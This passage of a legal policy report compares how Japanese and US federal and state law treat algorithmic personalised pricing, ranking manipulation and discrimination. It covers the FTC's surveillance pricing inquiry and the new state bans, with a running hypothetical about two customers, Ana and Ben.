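Legislators decided that explanations and case-by-case lawsuits were not enough for smartphones. The Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software, passed in June 2024 and fully in force since 18 December 2025, sets out in advance what the largest providers of operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines may not do. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) designated Apple, its Japanese subsidiary iTunes and Google under the Act in March 2025.

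A designated firm may not discriminate unjustly between app developers or treat them unfairly in other ways. It may not block rival app stores or stop developers from using other payment systems, except where it needs to protect security, privacy or children. A designated search engine may not favour its own services over competing ones in its results without good reason. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts a similar restriction on gatekeepers. The JFTC can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales in Japan, or 30% for repeat offenders, which is far larger than a ¥1 million fine. It doesn't have to prove that a developer depends on the platform.

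Shoppers benefit indirectly, through more choice and perhaps lower fees. If Google placed its own hotel service above a competitor's in the results, the competitor could rely on the act. But Ben could not use it to complain that his search results led to more expensive hotels than Ana's.

### What protects shoppers

Japan's main law on price claims is the Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations, which the Consumer Affairs Agency enforces. It prohibits firms from making their prices or terms look much better than they really are. A travel site that promised its top members preferential rates and then charged them more, as Trip.com did in China, would probably break this law. Charging one customer more than another without making a false claim about the price would not break it.

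The act may still make personalised prices awkward to advertise. Under the agency's guidelines, a shop that advertises "¥22,000, usually ¥30,000" must generally have sold the product at ¥30,000 for a considerable part of the recent past. A shop that gives each customer a different price may have no usual price to cite. The surcharge for breaking the rule is normally 3% of the sales concerned. A separate law on mail order and other direct selling requires online shops to show the total price on the final confirmation screen, but not to explain how they set it.

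The Act on the Protection of Personal Information has no direct counterpart to the GDPR's Article 22. A firm can therefore let an algorithm refuse a customer without offering a human review or an explanation of its logic. The act requires the firm to state the purpose for which it uses personal data. Under official guidelines, a firm that analyses browsing or purchase records must describe this clearly enough for people to foresee it. "To improve our services" would not be enough for a firm that scores customers. Article 19 of the act also forbids uses of personal data that could encourage or bring about unlawful or unjust acts, and the guidelines give illegal discrimination against job applicants by sex or nationality as an example.

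A scandal broke in 2019 over Recruit Career, which ran the job site Rikunabi and had been selling employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. The data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, intervened because the company had passed on students' data without proper consent, not because students had any right to be free of such predictions. A hotel site that did not share its predictions and properly described its purposes would face much less legal risk.

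The Commission must review the act every three years. In the latest review, an expert group considered administrative fines (Miyake, 2025). The Commission's January 2026 reform plan included such fines and stronger protection for children's and facial-recognition data. It also proposed loosening consent requirements for some statistical uses, including AI development, but did not propose a right to refuse automated decisions.

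Japanese law offers weaker protection against discrimination than EU law. No general statute forbids private businesses to discriminate by race, so victims must rely on ordinary tort law, which courts interpret in light of the constitution and the UN convention on racial discrimination. In 2002 a court in Sapporo ordered a bathhouse in Otaru that had turned away people who looked foreign to pay three plaintiffs ¥1 million each. A shop whose algorithm charged more in districts where many foreign residents live would be much harder to sue, because the plaintiffs would first have to discover the pattern.

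The competition rules protect consumers in some cases. Under the JFTC's 2019 guidelines, a platform can be found to have abused a superior position over consumers who give it personal data in return for a service. The examples concern how firms collect and use data, such as collecting it without stating a purpose, and do not include charging people different prices. Another rule forbids firms to charge customers unjustly different prices, but only where this threatens fair competition. A JFTC study group on algorithms and AI, whose March 2021 opinion is mentioned in Clifford Chance (2022), looked at personalised prices mainly for that risk. A firm might, for example, offer very low prices only to a rival's customers to drive the rival out of the market. A firm that charges Ben ¥2,000 more because it predicts he is in a hurry does not harm a competitor.

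Government advisers on consumer law have gone further than the statutes. In October 2024, a panel on reforming consumer law published interim conclusions that made consumers' vulnerability the starting point of the law. The panel considered how digital technology affects consumers' transactions and combined binding rules with voluntary ones. The Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, had the panel's report on its agenda in July 2025 (消費者委員会, 2025). Another expert panel, reporting in December 2024, warned of firms' overwhelming technical advantage over consumers and of designs that steer people without their noticing, such as countdown timers. Its main proposal was to give consumers better technology, including tools that record evidence of harm. Such tools could help shoppers compare prices, but Ben would still need a rule that entitled him to complain about what he found.

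### AI without penalties

Japan has taken the same voluntary approach to AI. The AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly encourages research and use. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice, but the act has no fines and no list of banned or high-risk systems.

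The AI Guidelines for Business are also voluntary. In them, METI and the communications ministry ask companies to avoid unfair bias and discrimination and to keep human judgement in the process where appropriate. The guidelines cover AI agents because they define AI systems to include those with varying degrees of autonomy. METI's guidance on electronic commerce also discusses purchases through smart speakers, including orders the device mishears, but it focuses on whether the contract binds the customer.

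The JFTC has been studying generative AI as a competition issue. In 2024 it identified the risk that a company's AI model might favour the company's own products in its answers. The concern is similar to the one about rankings, and competing sellers are again the most obvious group that would be harmed.

### Sellers, shoppers and light regulation

Japan arguably protects sellers more than shoppers. A seller on a designated mall gets notice, reasons and a complaints channel, and can ask a court to examine an algorithm, while a shopper gets a list of ranking factors. The government can reply that treating sellers fairly also helps shoppers, because an honest ranking leads them to better offers. The Tabelog judgment partly supports this, since the High Court allowed the unequal treatment of restaurants largely to protect diners' trust. But every diner saw the same scores, and the argument is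 weaker when a platform shows each shopper something different, because a ranking that is fair to sellers overall can still steer some people towards more expensive offers.

There is a reasonable case for regulating lightly. Nobody has shown that personalised prices are common in Japan, and a broad ban could discourage discounts that customers like. Algorithms change faster than statutes. Officials who talk to platforms every year may also learn of a problem sooner than judges, who ruled on Tabelog's 2019 change in 2022 and again in 2024. If persuasion fails, regulators can tighten the rules, as they did for smartphones.

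This approach relies on someone noticing the problem. Sellers usually do, because they watch their sales every day and can tell METI when a ranking change hurts them. Shoppers do not see what others pay, so few will complain about personalized pricing even if it becomes common. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no rule is needed. Under the present system, METI could partly address this by asking designated malls to state in their yearly reports whether they vary prices between customers and, if so, what data they use.

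## United States federal law on unequal treatment

No US federal law requires a business to charge all its customers the same price or serve them equally well. The booking site may quote Ben $155 and Ana $140, put more expensive hotels at the top of Ben's list and leave him with a chatbot, all without a good reason. It breaks federal law mainly if it deceives Ben, or if it treats him worse because of a protected trait in a sector that a civil rights statute covers. Several states have stricter rules on pricing.

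By default, US federal law lets sellers choose their customers and terms, and customers who dislike the terms can shop elsewhere. Congress has made exceptions one sector at a time, so a customer's protection depends heavily on what they are buying.

### What the civil rights statutes cover

| Statute | Where it applies | Traits | Must the victim prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Hotels, restaurants, petrol stations, places of entertainment | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Unsettled |
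| Section 1981, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Almost any contract | Race, including ancestry and ethnic background | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act of 1968 | Sale, rental, financing and advertising of homes | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 | Every stage of a credit transaction | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights | Disputed |

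A hotel that charged a guest more because he is Black would break Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A clothes shop that did the same generally would not, because Congress left most retailers off the list of businesses the law covers. Title II also omits sex, so a nightclub can let women in free without breaking federal law. A customer who wins under Title II can get a court order against the business but no damages.

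Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 refers to a "place" of public accommodation, and judges disagree about whether a website can be one. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia held that AOL's chat rooms were not, and dismissed a Muslim subscriber's claim that the company had tolerated abuse there. Courts also disagree about similar wording in disability law. Some accept claims against purely online businesses, while others require a link to a physical location, such as the pizzerias that take orders through the Domino's app. A hotel-booking site has such a link, though it is not itself a hotel.

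A case against Airbnb might have settled the point. Gregory Selden, a Black traveller, said a host had turned him down and then accepted him when he applied under fake profiles of white men. The courts sent his claim to private arbitration because he had accepted that term when he signed up. Many online services have similar terms, so few such disputes produce a precedent.

Section 1981 applies to contracts wherever people make them, so the question about websites doesn't arise. It also allows damages, but the claimant must prove intentional discrimination. A 2020 Supreme Court ruling in a case against Comcast also requires the claimant to show that the outcome would have been different but for race. A firm that uses race in its pricing model therefore risks liability, but a firm whose model raises prices in mostly Black neighbourhoods because competitors are scarce there probably doesn't,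 unless someone chose that factor as a substitute for race.

The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act apply more readily to algorithms. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a Fair Housing Act case accusing Meta of using traits such as race and sex to decide which users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to change how it delivered them, though the case did not allege that anyone had been quoted a different rent. A customer could not use the same act against a hotel site, since a short hotel stay is not normally housing.

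### A price discrimination law for competing buyers

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 is the federal statute on price discrimination, but it does little for shoppers. Congress passed it to protect small grocers from chains that extracted lower prices from suppliers. It applies when a seller charges buyers different prices for goods of like grade and quality and the difference threatens competition. Sellers can defend the difference by showing that it reflects their costs or that they were matching a competitor's offer.

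The Robinson-Patman Act would not help Ana or Ben, because a hotel room is a service, not a good. Even if they were buying identical coats, they would not be competing to resell them, so the price gap would not harm competition between them. After years of rarely enforcing the act, the FTC sued the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's in December 2024 and PepsiCo a month later. Both suits alleged that small shops paid more than big ones. The agency dropped the PepsiCo case in May 2025.

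### The retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, by five votes to four, that a neutral housing policy can be unlawful because of its effects. A landlord's screening software can therefore violate the Fair Housing Act even if nobody meant to exclude anyone, unless the landlord can show a valid interest that a less harmful policy would not serve.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The administration argues that this liability pushes firms to balance outcomes by race, which is itself unequal treatment. Civil rights groups answer that a rule against intentional discrimination covers very little when a model finds its own patterns in the data. For algorithms, the civil rights groups' argument is stronger, because a developer can honestly deny any intent to discriminate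 while the model reproduces past racial disparities.

Agencies followed the order. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its credit rules, and the housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulation.

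None of this amends the statutes. Tenants can still sue under the 2015 ruling, but they have to find and pay for statistical evidence that a federal agency might once have gathered. Borrowers are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general accused it of using an underwriting model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The retreat changes little for hotel prices, because it was already doubtful that Title II covered unintended effects.

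### The FTC's powers and its study

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission pursue deceptive or unfair business practices in most sectors, whether or not they involve a protected trait. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

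Individuals cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC usually cannot fine a firm for a first violation unless the firm also broke a specific rule or an earlier order, and since 2021 it has found it harder to win refunds in court.

In July 2024, the FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, ordered eight companies, including McKinsey, Accenture and the pricing-software firm Revionics, to explain the tools they sold for setting individual prices. Staff published preliminary findings in January 2025, days before Khan left. The tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history and even mouse movements, and the suppliers had at least 250 clients. Staff mentioned groups such as new parents and first-time car buyers as possible targets, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies that charge you a "personalized price"* (2026). They also raised the risk of discrimination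 against disadvantaged groups, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*.

The findings showed what the tools could do, but not what any shop had charged. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became chair later that month, dissented from the release and then closed the study. The agency explained that it had questioned "middlemen" and learned nothing about actual pricing decisions, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a poor reason for Ferguson to have kept the full findings private. Hepner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in August that surveillance pricing was nearly ubiquitous in online retail, which is more than the study established.

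Ferguson opened his own inquiry in October 2026, sending orders to sellers. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They must document the inputs and procedures they use to set prices, and the ride and delivery firms must do the same for workers' pay. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the first answers should arrive around mid-December. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC may study the airlines but generally can't sue them for unfair or deceptive pricing, because the Transportation Department handles those cases.

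### The draft statement of August 2026

The FTC assumes in its draft that shoppers expect uniform prices in ordinary shops and on product pages, so a retailer that personalised a price there without disclosing it would probably break Section 5. The same presumption would not apply in markets where individual prices are an established norm, such as those where buyers haggle.

The draft sets a demanding standard for the notice. Telling Ben that he has a "specially selected" price would probably mislead him. It might be enough to tell him that the site estimated his willingness to pay from earlier purchases on the same account, provided this was accurate and complete. He could then spot any mistake in the data. The FTC points to credit law as a model, since lenders who charge more because of a credit report must already tell the borrower.

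Several of the draft's examples concern customers' need more than their wealth. A hotel raises its price for someone it believes is travelling to a funeral. A ride-hailing firm charges more for a trip to hospital because its data suggest an emergency, or because the passenger has no rival app installed. A grocer charges a household with several children more for milk. Under the draft, each practice would raise concerns if the firm did not disclose it adequately. Firms may also break Section 5 by using personal data without consent to set prices, even if they bought the data from someone else.

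The FTC stops short of banning personalised pricing because it believes Congress has not given it the power to prohibit the practice in all circumstances. It would have to show that each practice caused more injury than benefit, and the economic evidence is mixed. But the draft leaves open whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the firm discloses them. This gap is important because a passenger in a medical emergency still has to pay the price, even after reading an honest notice.

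Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments. The House Oversight Committee (2026) praised the draft and asked for a briefing, noting that several companies in its own inquiry owned patents on technology for tracking shoppers' behaviour. Retailers were warier. The National Retail Federation told Durbin that shops wanted to keep offering loyalty rewards, and NACS (2026), the convenience-store association, saw significant risks to these programmes and discounts.

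Daniel Gilman, a former FTC official, makes the most detailed case against the draft. In *Fine Print for Every Price*, Gilman (2026) asks how many consumers must expect a uniform price before it becomes unlawful not to disclose a personalised one. He also argues that disclosure costs money and can change buyers' behaviour in ways that destroy some of the benefits, and that the studies the FTC cites do not support its pessimism about more sophisticated pricing. The first objection is sound, because the draft does not explain how the FTC would measure expectations, or what happens once personalised prices become so common that shoppers expect them. On the FTC's reasoning, the duty to disclose could then shrink as the practice spreads.

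Consumer groups also objected, but they wanted stronger protections. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its allies urged the FTC to treat surveillance pricing itself as unfair. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, asked for limits on harmful uses of data and more control for consumers.

The FTC's statement is not final, and in late October Smalley still described it as proposed. NACS and other associations wanted 60 more days for comments, but the FTC (2026) extended the deadline by seven, to 25 September. Even a final version would not bind courts or companies, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing law.

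### Why a ranking may count as speech

The draft covers prices, so much steering would fall outside it. *When Pricing Gets Personal*, an article in the American Bar Association's *Antitrust Source*, describes how firms can steer customers by using profiles to put higher-priced options first or to withhold promotions from regulars who would buy anyway. Federal regulators can act if a site lies about its rankings. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a loan-comparison site that had advertised objective rankings while selling places in them. A rule on the order itself would face a First Amendment objection, because choosing and arranging other people's material can be protected speech.

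*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the leading Supreme Court case. Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The majority reasoned that a platform that compiles and orders posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back without upholding or striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, which might include how a marketplace such as Etsy displays its reviews.

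The justices also declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. A hotel list that puts expensive rooms first because Ben is likely to click on them looks much more like that kind of feed than like an editor's front page. The site could reply that its list is an opinion about which hotels suit Ben. A federal court in New York accepted a similar argument for the search engine Baidu in 2014.

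Even if the list is speech, the government could still regulate it in some ways. In 1973 the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh forbid a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into "male" and "female" columns, because the sorting furthered illegal discrimination in hiring. A rule against ordering home listings by the viewer's race should be constitutional for the same reason. A general duty to rank everyone's hotels alike would be much harder to defend. Prices are easier to regulate because courts treat what a seller charges as conduct, although a law on how the seller describes the price regulates speech. A mandatory notice is harder to defend than a price rule but easier to defend than a general ranking duty. Courts usually accept required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and about a firm's own service, and the suit against New York's pricing notice depends on whether that notice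 qualifies.

Platforms have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally stops courts from treating them as the publisher of other people's content. Several appeals courts have applied this immunity to algorithmic recommendations. The Third Circuit disagreed in August 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". It reasoned that if a platform's curation is its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, the platform cannot also claim immunity for it as somebody else's. Six months later, the Fourth Circuit upheld immunity for Facebook's ranking, so immunity depends on where the claimant sues.

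Section 230 immunity does not protect a site's own prices or promises. A site can also lose the immunity by building discrimination into its design. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied it to Roommates.com for requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtering listings by the answers.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal law restricts personalised pricing so little that the main limits come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems. Its definition of these systems included software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a decision, so it would very probably have blocked laws aimed at pricing algorithms. The Senate struck out the moratorium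 in July by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the burdensome ones. State pricing laws were not its main target, but the order objected to laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and opponents of pricing notices that states require could use that language. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to win in court.

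The same order told the FTC to explain when its power over deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful outputs. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, argued in comments to the agency that Section 5 overrides a state law only when the two are incompatible. On that reading, Section 5 would not override state pricing laws. A shop can give both New York's notice and the FTC's, and it can obey a state ban without breaking a federal rule, because the FTC Act gives it no right to personalise prices. The administration's position is also awkward because its own draft would require a fuller notice than some of the state laws it might challenge. Forkast (2026) described the two federal policies as pulling in different directions.

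In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but leave in place states' general laws against fraud and harm to consumers. A state ban on personalised pricing could be treated as either kind of law. It protects consumers, but most such bans specifically target prices that a firm sets with personal data or an algorithm, so a company would argue that they are AI laws.

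## State bans and disclosure rules in the United States

A shop that knows nothing about its customers has to charge them all the same price, so those who would have paid more keep the difference. State legislators argue that personal data remove this protection, because sellers can estimate the most each person will pay and charge close to it. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology says consumers are losing the advantage they always had of being essentially anonymous when sellers set prices.

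Supporters of state laws cite several examples. New York City's council pointed to a ride-hailing company whistleblower who said its app charged more to people whose phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way home. A San Francisco reporter found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit over prices in its app that changed when customers moved between the car park and the store.

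Notices do not remove the seller's advantage. Ben can read that the booking site used his data, but he still has to pay $155 or spend the evening looking elsewhere. The privacy organisation EPIC called New York's disclosure law a good first step and argued that a ban would protect people much better (*New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026).

A ban might not change many prices in ordinary shops. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, said in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that surveillance pricing was not all that widespread among mainstream retailers, though it was spreading. Some of the evidence for bans also concerns a different practice. NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* cites price gaps at Instacart that could add about $1,200 a year to a family's grocery bill.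 Those gaps probably came from a random test, which a law against pricing from personal data would not obviously stop.

### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, applies to any entity that does business in the state, regardless of its size or what it sells. Personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

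The act exempts insurers, financial institutions that federal privacy law covers, and prices offered to people with subscription contracts, according to *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, a weekly update from the policy-tracking service MultiState. Ride-hailing firms also don't have to give the notice when they use a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

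Customers may have seen the sentence on food-delivery apps, according to the law firm Proskauer. Like the EU's notice, the sentence doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price. Ana and Ben would both see it, although her room costs $140 and his costs $155.

The National Retail Federation (2025) sued in July 2025 to block the act. It argued that the state was forcing shops to express a misleading and disputed government opinion about their prices. It also said there was no evidence that algorithmic pricing harmed consumers, and that the exemptions for whole sectors were arbitrary.

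Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. Stempel reported for Reuters that the judge found no plausible claim that the act violated retailers' freedom of speech. Rakoff applied the lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a disclosure must also be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The law firm Benesch reports that the judge considered New York's disclosure factual and uncontroversial.

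The ruling is convincing on this point because the act requires the sentence only when it is true. The retailers are right that a true sentence can still mislead. A loyalty-card holder who sees it beside a 40-cent discount may think the shop is overcharging them, but the shop can add a line explaining that the data lowered the price.

In its appeal, the National Retail Federation (2026) argued that the judge should not have used the *Zauderer* test, and that it was too early in the case to choose any test. The notice requirement was still law in September 2026, according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a comparison of the state rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Winning might not help the retailers much in the long run, because a state that could no longer require the notice could still try to ban the practice.

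### Three bans compared

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey each passed a ban in 2026, but only Maryland's is in force. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked more than 100 pricing bills that year, and its *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) found that the three states had not adopted a common scope or definitions.

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet (about 1,400 square metres) and food-delivery services | Retail sellers and delivery services; other online sellers must give a notice | Anyone selling the goods covered |
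| Goods covered | Food exempt from sales tax | Retail goods, including digital goods | Groceries, including cleaning, beauty and pet products |
| Only increases banned? | Yes | No, but many discounts are exempt | No |
| Loyalty schemes | Allowed if any consumer may join | Allowed if members actively enrol and the seller posts the terms | Allowed if members opt in and get uniform, disclosed terms |
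| Cost differences | Allowed, along with differences in local supply and demand | Allowed if justifiable | Allowed if reasonable, with at most one price change in 24 hours |
| Consent to a personal price | Allowed if the consumer gives data in return for the price | No general exception | No general exception |
| Who may sue | Attorney general's office, after giving 45 days to correct the problem | Attorney general | Attorney general and customers |
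| Start date | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

Future of Privacy Forum says Connecticut's rules start on 1 February 2027, the date in the first of three acts that the governor signed within nine days. But Greenberg Traurig says the rules that apply are in the last of the three, signed on 4 June, and start on 1 July.

Suppose Ana and Ben each order a jar of the same peanut butter from a large supermarket's app. Ben pays $5.40 and Ana pays $5.00 because the app has learned from their purchase histories that he always buys this brand and that she switches when the price rises.

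Whether a supermarket breaks Maryland's law depends on which price is the normal one. If everyone else pays $5.00 and the app charges Ben 40 cents extra, the supermarket breaks the law. If the normal price is $5.40 and the app offers Ana 40 cents off to keep her as a customer, the supermarket is probably within the law, because the act allows promotions and retention offers. A supermarket can therefore raise the normal price to $5.40 and give discounts to everyone except its most loyal customers, and Ben still pays $5.40.

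The supermarket might have another defense in Maryland. An earlier version of the bill also forbade using personal data to charge a "group of consumers" more, but legislators removed those words. If the app puts Ben in a segment of 5,000 brand-loyal shoppers and charges them all $5.40, the supermarket can argue that it did not set a price for an individual consumer. Even if it loses that argument, it can avoid any penalty by correcting the problem within 45 days of the state's notice.

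Connecticut's ban covers prices for groups as well as individuals, so the argument about segments would fail there. Ana's discount would be lawful only if the supermarket prominently posted the discounted price and its terms in language an average consumer could understand. Ben could then read that the app offers 40 cents off to customers it hopes to keep, though he might still not qualify.

New Jersey has the strictest rule on discounts. Its act covers any price variation that an algorithm produces from personal data, so the supermarket could not defend Ana's $5.00 by showing that it was a reduction. The supermarket would have to publish the conditions for the discount and give it to everyone who met them, which an app that privately picks out shoppers likely to leave could hardly do. The supermarket could lawfully offer $5.00 to every member of its loyalty scheme on the same terms, but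 it could not use the members' data for another purpose without their consent.

New Jersey is also the only one of the three where Ben could sue. A violation counts as consumer fraud under state law, which allows triple damages. Triple 40 cents is only $1.20, so a claim would make sense only if many customers joined it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear how a court would calculate the loss. Ben would argue that he should have paid $5.00, and the supermarket would argue that everyone would have paid $5.40 if it had not used personal data.

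If Ana and Ben had bought shampoo instead, New Jersey's and Connecticut's acts would still apply, but Maryland's ban on higher prices would not, because shampoo isn't tax-exempt food. Maryland's rule on protected traits is wider and covers any consumer product that a covered shop sells. The shop may not use data that reveal traits such as a customer's race or religion to deny that customer an advantage it gives others.

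Ben's hotel room falls outside all three bans. But in Connecticut, a booking site that isn't a retail seller would have to show him the online notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", unless $155 was the genuine market price. This notice is more useful than New York's because he would learn from it that his data raised the price. It also gives the site a stronger reason to stop raising prices this way, since few firms would want to display it.

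### Bills waiting for a signature

New York's legislature has voted to replace the state's required notice with a ban. The One Fair Price Act passed on 4 June 2026, by 39 votes to 21 in the Senate and 100 to 42 in the Assembly, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The bill would forbid businesses to use an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. It would also forbid them to collect, share or keep personal data for that purpose. Unlike the three enacted bans, it would cover hotels, flights and most other services as well as goods.

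The bill exempts insurers, prices based on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws require or expressly authorise. Firms could still offer loyalty rewards and discounts for groups such as pensioners, veterans and teachers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act*, firms would have to make these offers uniformly available to everyone who met published criteria, and a firm that applied a discount automatically would have to tell the customer they were eligible.

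Dynamic pricing would remain legal. A firm whose algorithm changes prices more than once a day would have to disclose how often prices might change and what conditions affect them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if greater. During negotiations, legislators dropped a provision that would have let individuals sue.

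Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on the bill. Smalley reports that it was still unsigned in mid-November. Hochul had acted on 61 bills by 23 November, but the pricing bill was probably not among them, because *Full list* (Clark, 2026) does not mention it in the highlights, where such a contested measure would likely appear. She may sign it on condition that legislators amend it in the new session, which Greenberg Traurig warns could materially change its terms. If she signs in December, the ban will start in June 2027 at the earliest.

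New York City's council passed a similar ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. It would apply to businesses that sell or rent goods or services in the city, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Small businesses would get a chance to correct a violation first, according to The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill but had not signed it by 4 December, according to *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) on the tracker intro.nyc. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law without a signature unless the mayor vetoes it within 30 days, so the ban is likely to become law in mid-December.

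Seattle was the first city to act. Its council voted 7–2 in September to ban personalised grocery prices, according to KIRO 7's *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data* (2026), and the ban was signed into law in October. Grocers must also post prices clearly and make them equally available, according to Wixey's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

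California's attempt to ban surveillance pricing by retailers appears to have failed. The Assembly passed AB 2564, which had several exceptions, but the bill was still pending in August. In mid-November, after the governor's deadline for signing the year's bills, neither Smalley nor EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* listed California among the places with bans. The two-year legislative session has also ended, so supporters will need a new bill.

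California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts software through which rival firms use each other's data to set prices. Connecticut, New Jersey and Washington State have passed comparable laws on software that recommends rents. These laws address collusion rather than unequal treatment. Rent-recommendation software can leave every tenant paying the same inflated rent, and a landlord could comply with the laws while quoting two applicants different rents.

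### The Unruh Act and Tinder's older users

California's strongest rule on unequal prices is the Unruh Civil Rights Act of 1959, which entitles everyone in the state to full and equal services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". It lists protected traits such as sex, race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and immigration status. Courts treat the list as examples and have extended the act to other personal characteristics. Customers can sue, and a business that loses owes at least $4,000 for each offence, which makes small overcharges worth a lawsuit.

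Federal civil rights law doesn't cover most shops and doesn't clearly cover websites. California's Unruh Act does cover online businesses, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that a person turned away by a website's discriminatory terms can sue without first signing up.

In 2015 the dating app Tinder introduced a paid plan, Tinder Plus. Allan Candelore, a Californian user, sued on behalf of people aged 30 and over, who he said had to pay $19.99 a month while younger users paid $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder replied that its market research had found that younger users had tighter budgets and needed a lower price. A trial judge dismissed the case, accepting this as a reasonable business reason for charging them less.

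A California appeal court revived the claim in 2018. Age is not on the Unruh Act's list, but the court held that Tinder had no sufficient reason to use it as a stand-in for income. Some people over 30 are poor and some under 30 are well off, and the act protects each person from being charged according to a generalisation about their group. The court distinguished discounts for children and pensioners, which often rest on public policy that the legislature has endorsed. It decided only that Candelore's allegations, if true, described a violation, not that Tinder was liable. Tinder agreed in 2025 to pay about $60 million to settle the case.

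The court rejected the usual economic justification for group pricing. Tinder's research may have been right about the average user in each group, but that was no defence. A Californian aged 35 could object to the higher price however clearly Tinder announced it, whereas in the European Union Tinder promised only not to vary prices by age without telling people.

Ordinary subscription tiers do not violate California's Unruh Civil Rights Act if anyone can buy each one at the same price. In a 1991 case about a landlord who required tenants to earn three times the rent, the California Supreme Court refused to extend the act to economic distinctions. A firm may therefore give better service to people who pay more. But the act covers quality of service as well as price, so a firm may not charge women more for the same plan or give older subscribers a slower version of it.

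Inferred tiers are harder to challenge because the 1991 decision also requires intentional discrimination, except in certain disability claims. If a firm deliberately uses a subscriber's age to predict what they will pay, its position is close to Tinder's. If its model uses only spending habits and happens to put most older subscribers in a worse tier, those subscribers would probably lose under the Unruh Act. They would need evidence that the firm chose those habits as a substitute for age, and usually only the firm has that evidence.

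### Lost discounts and conflicting rules

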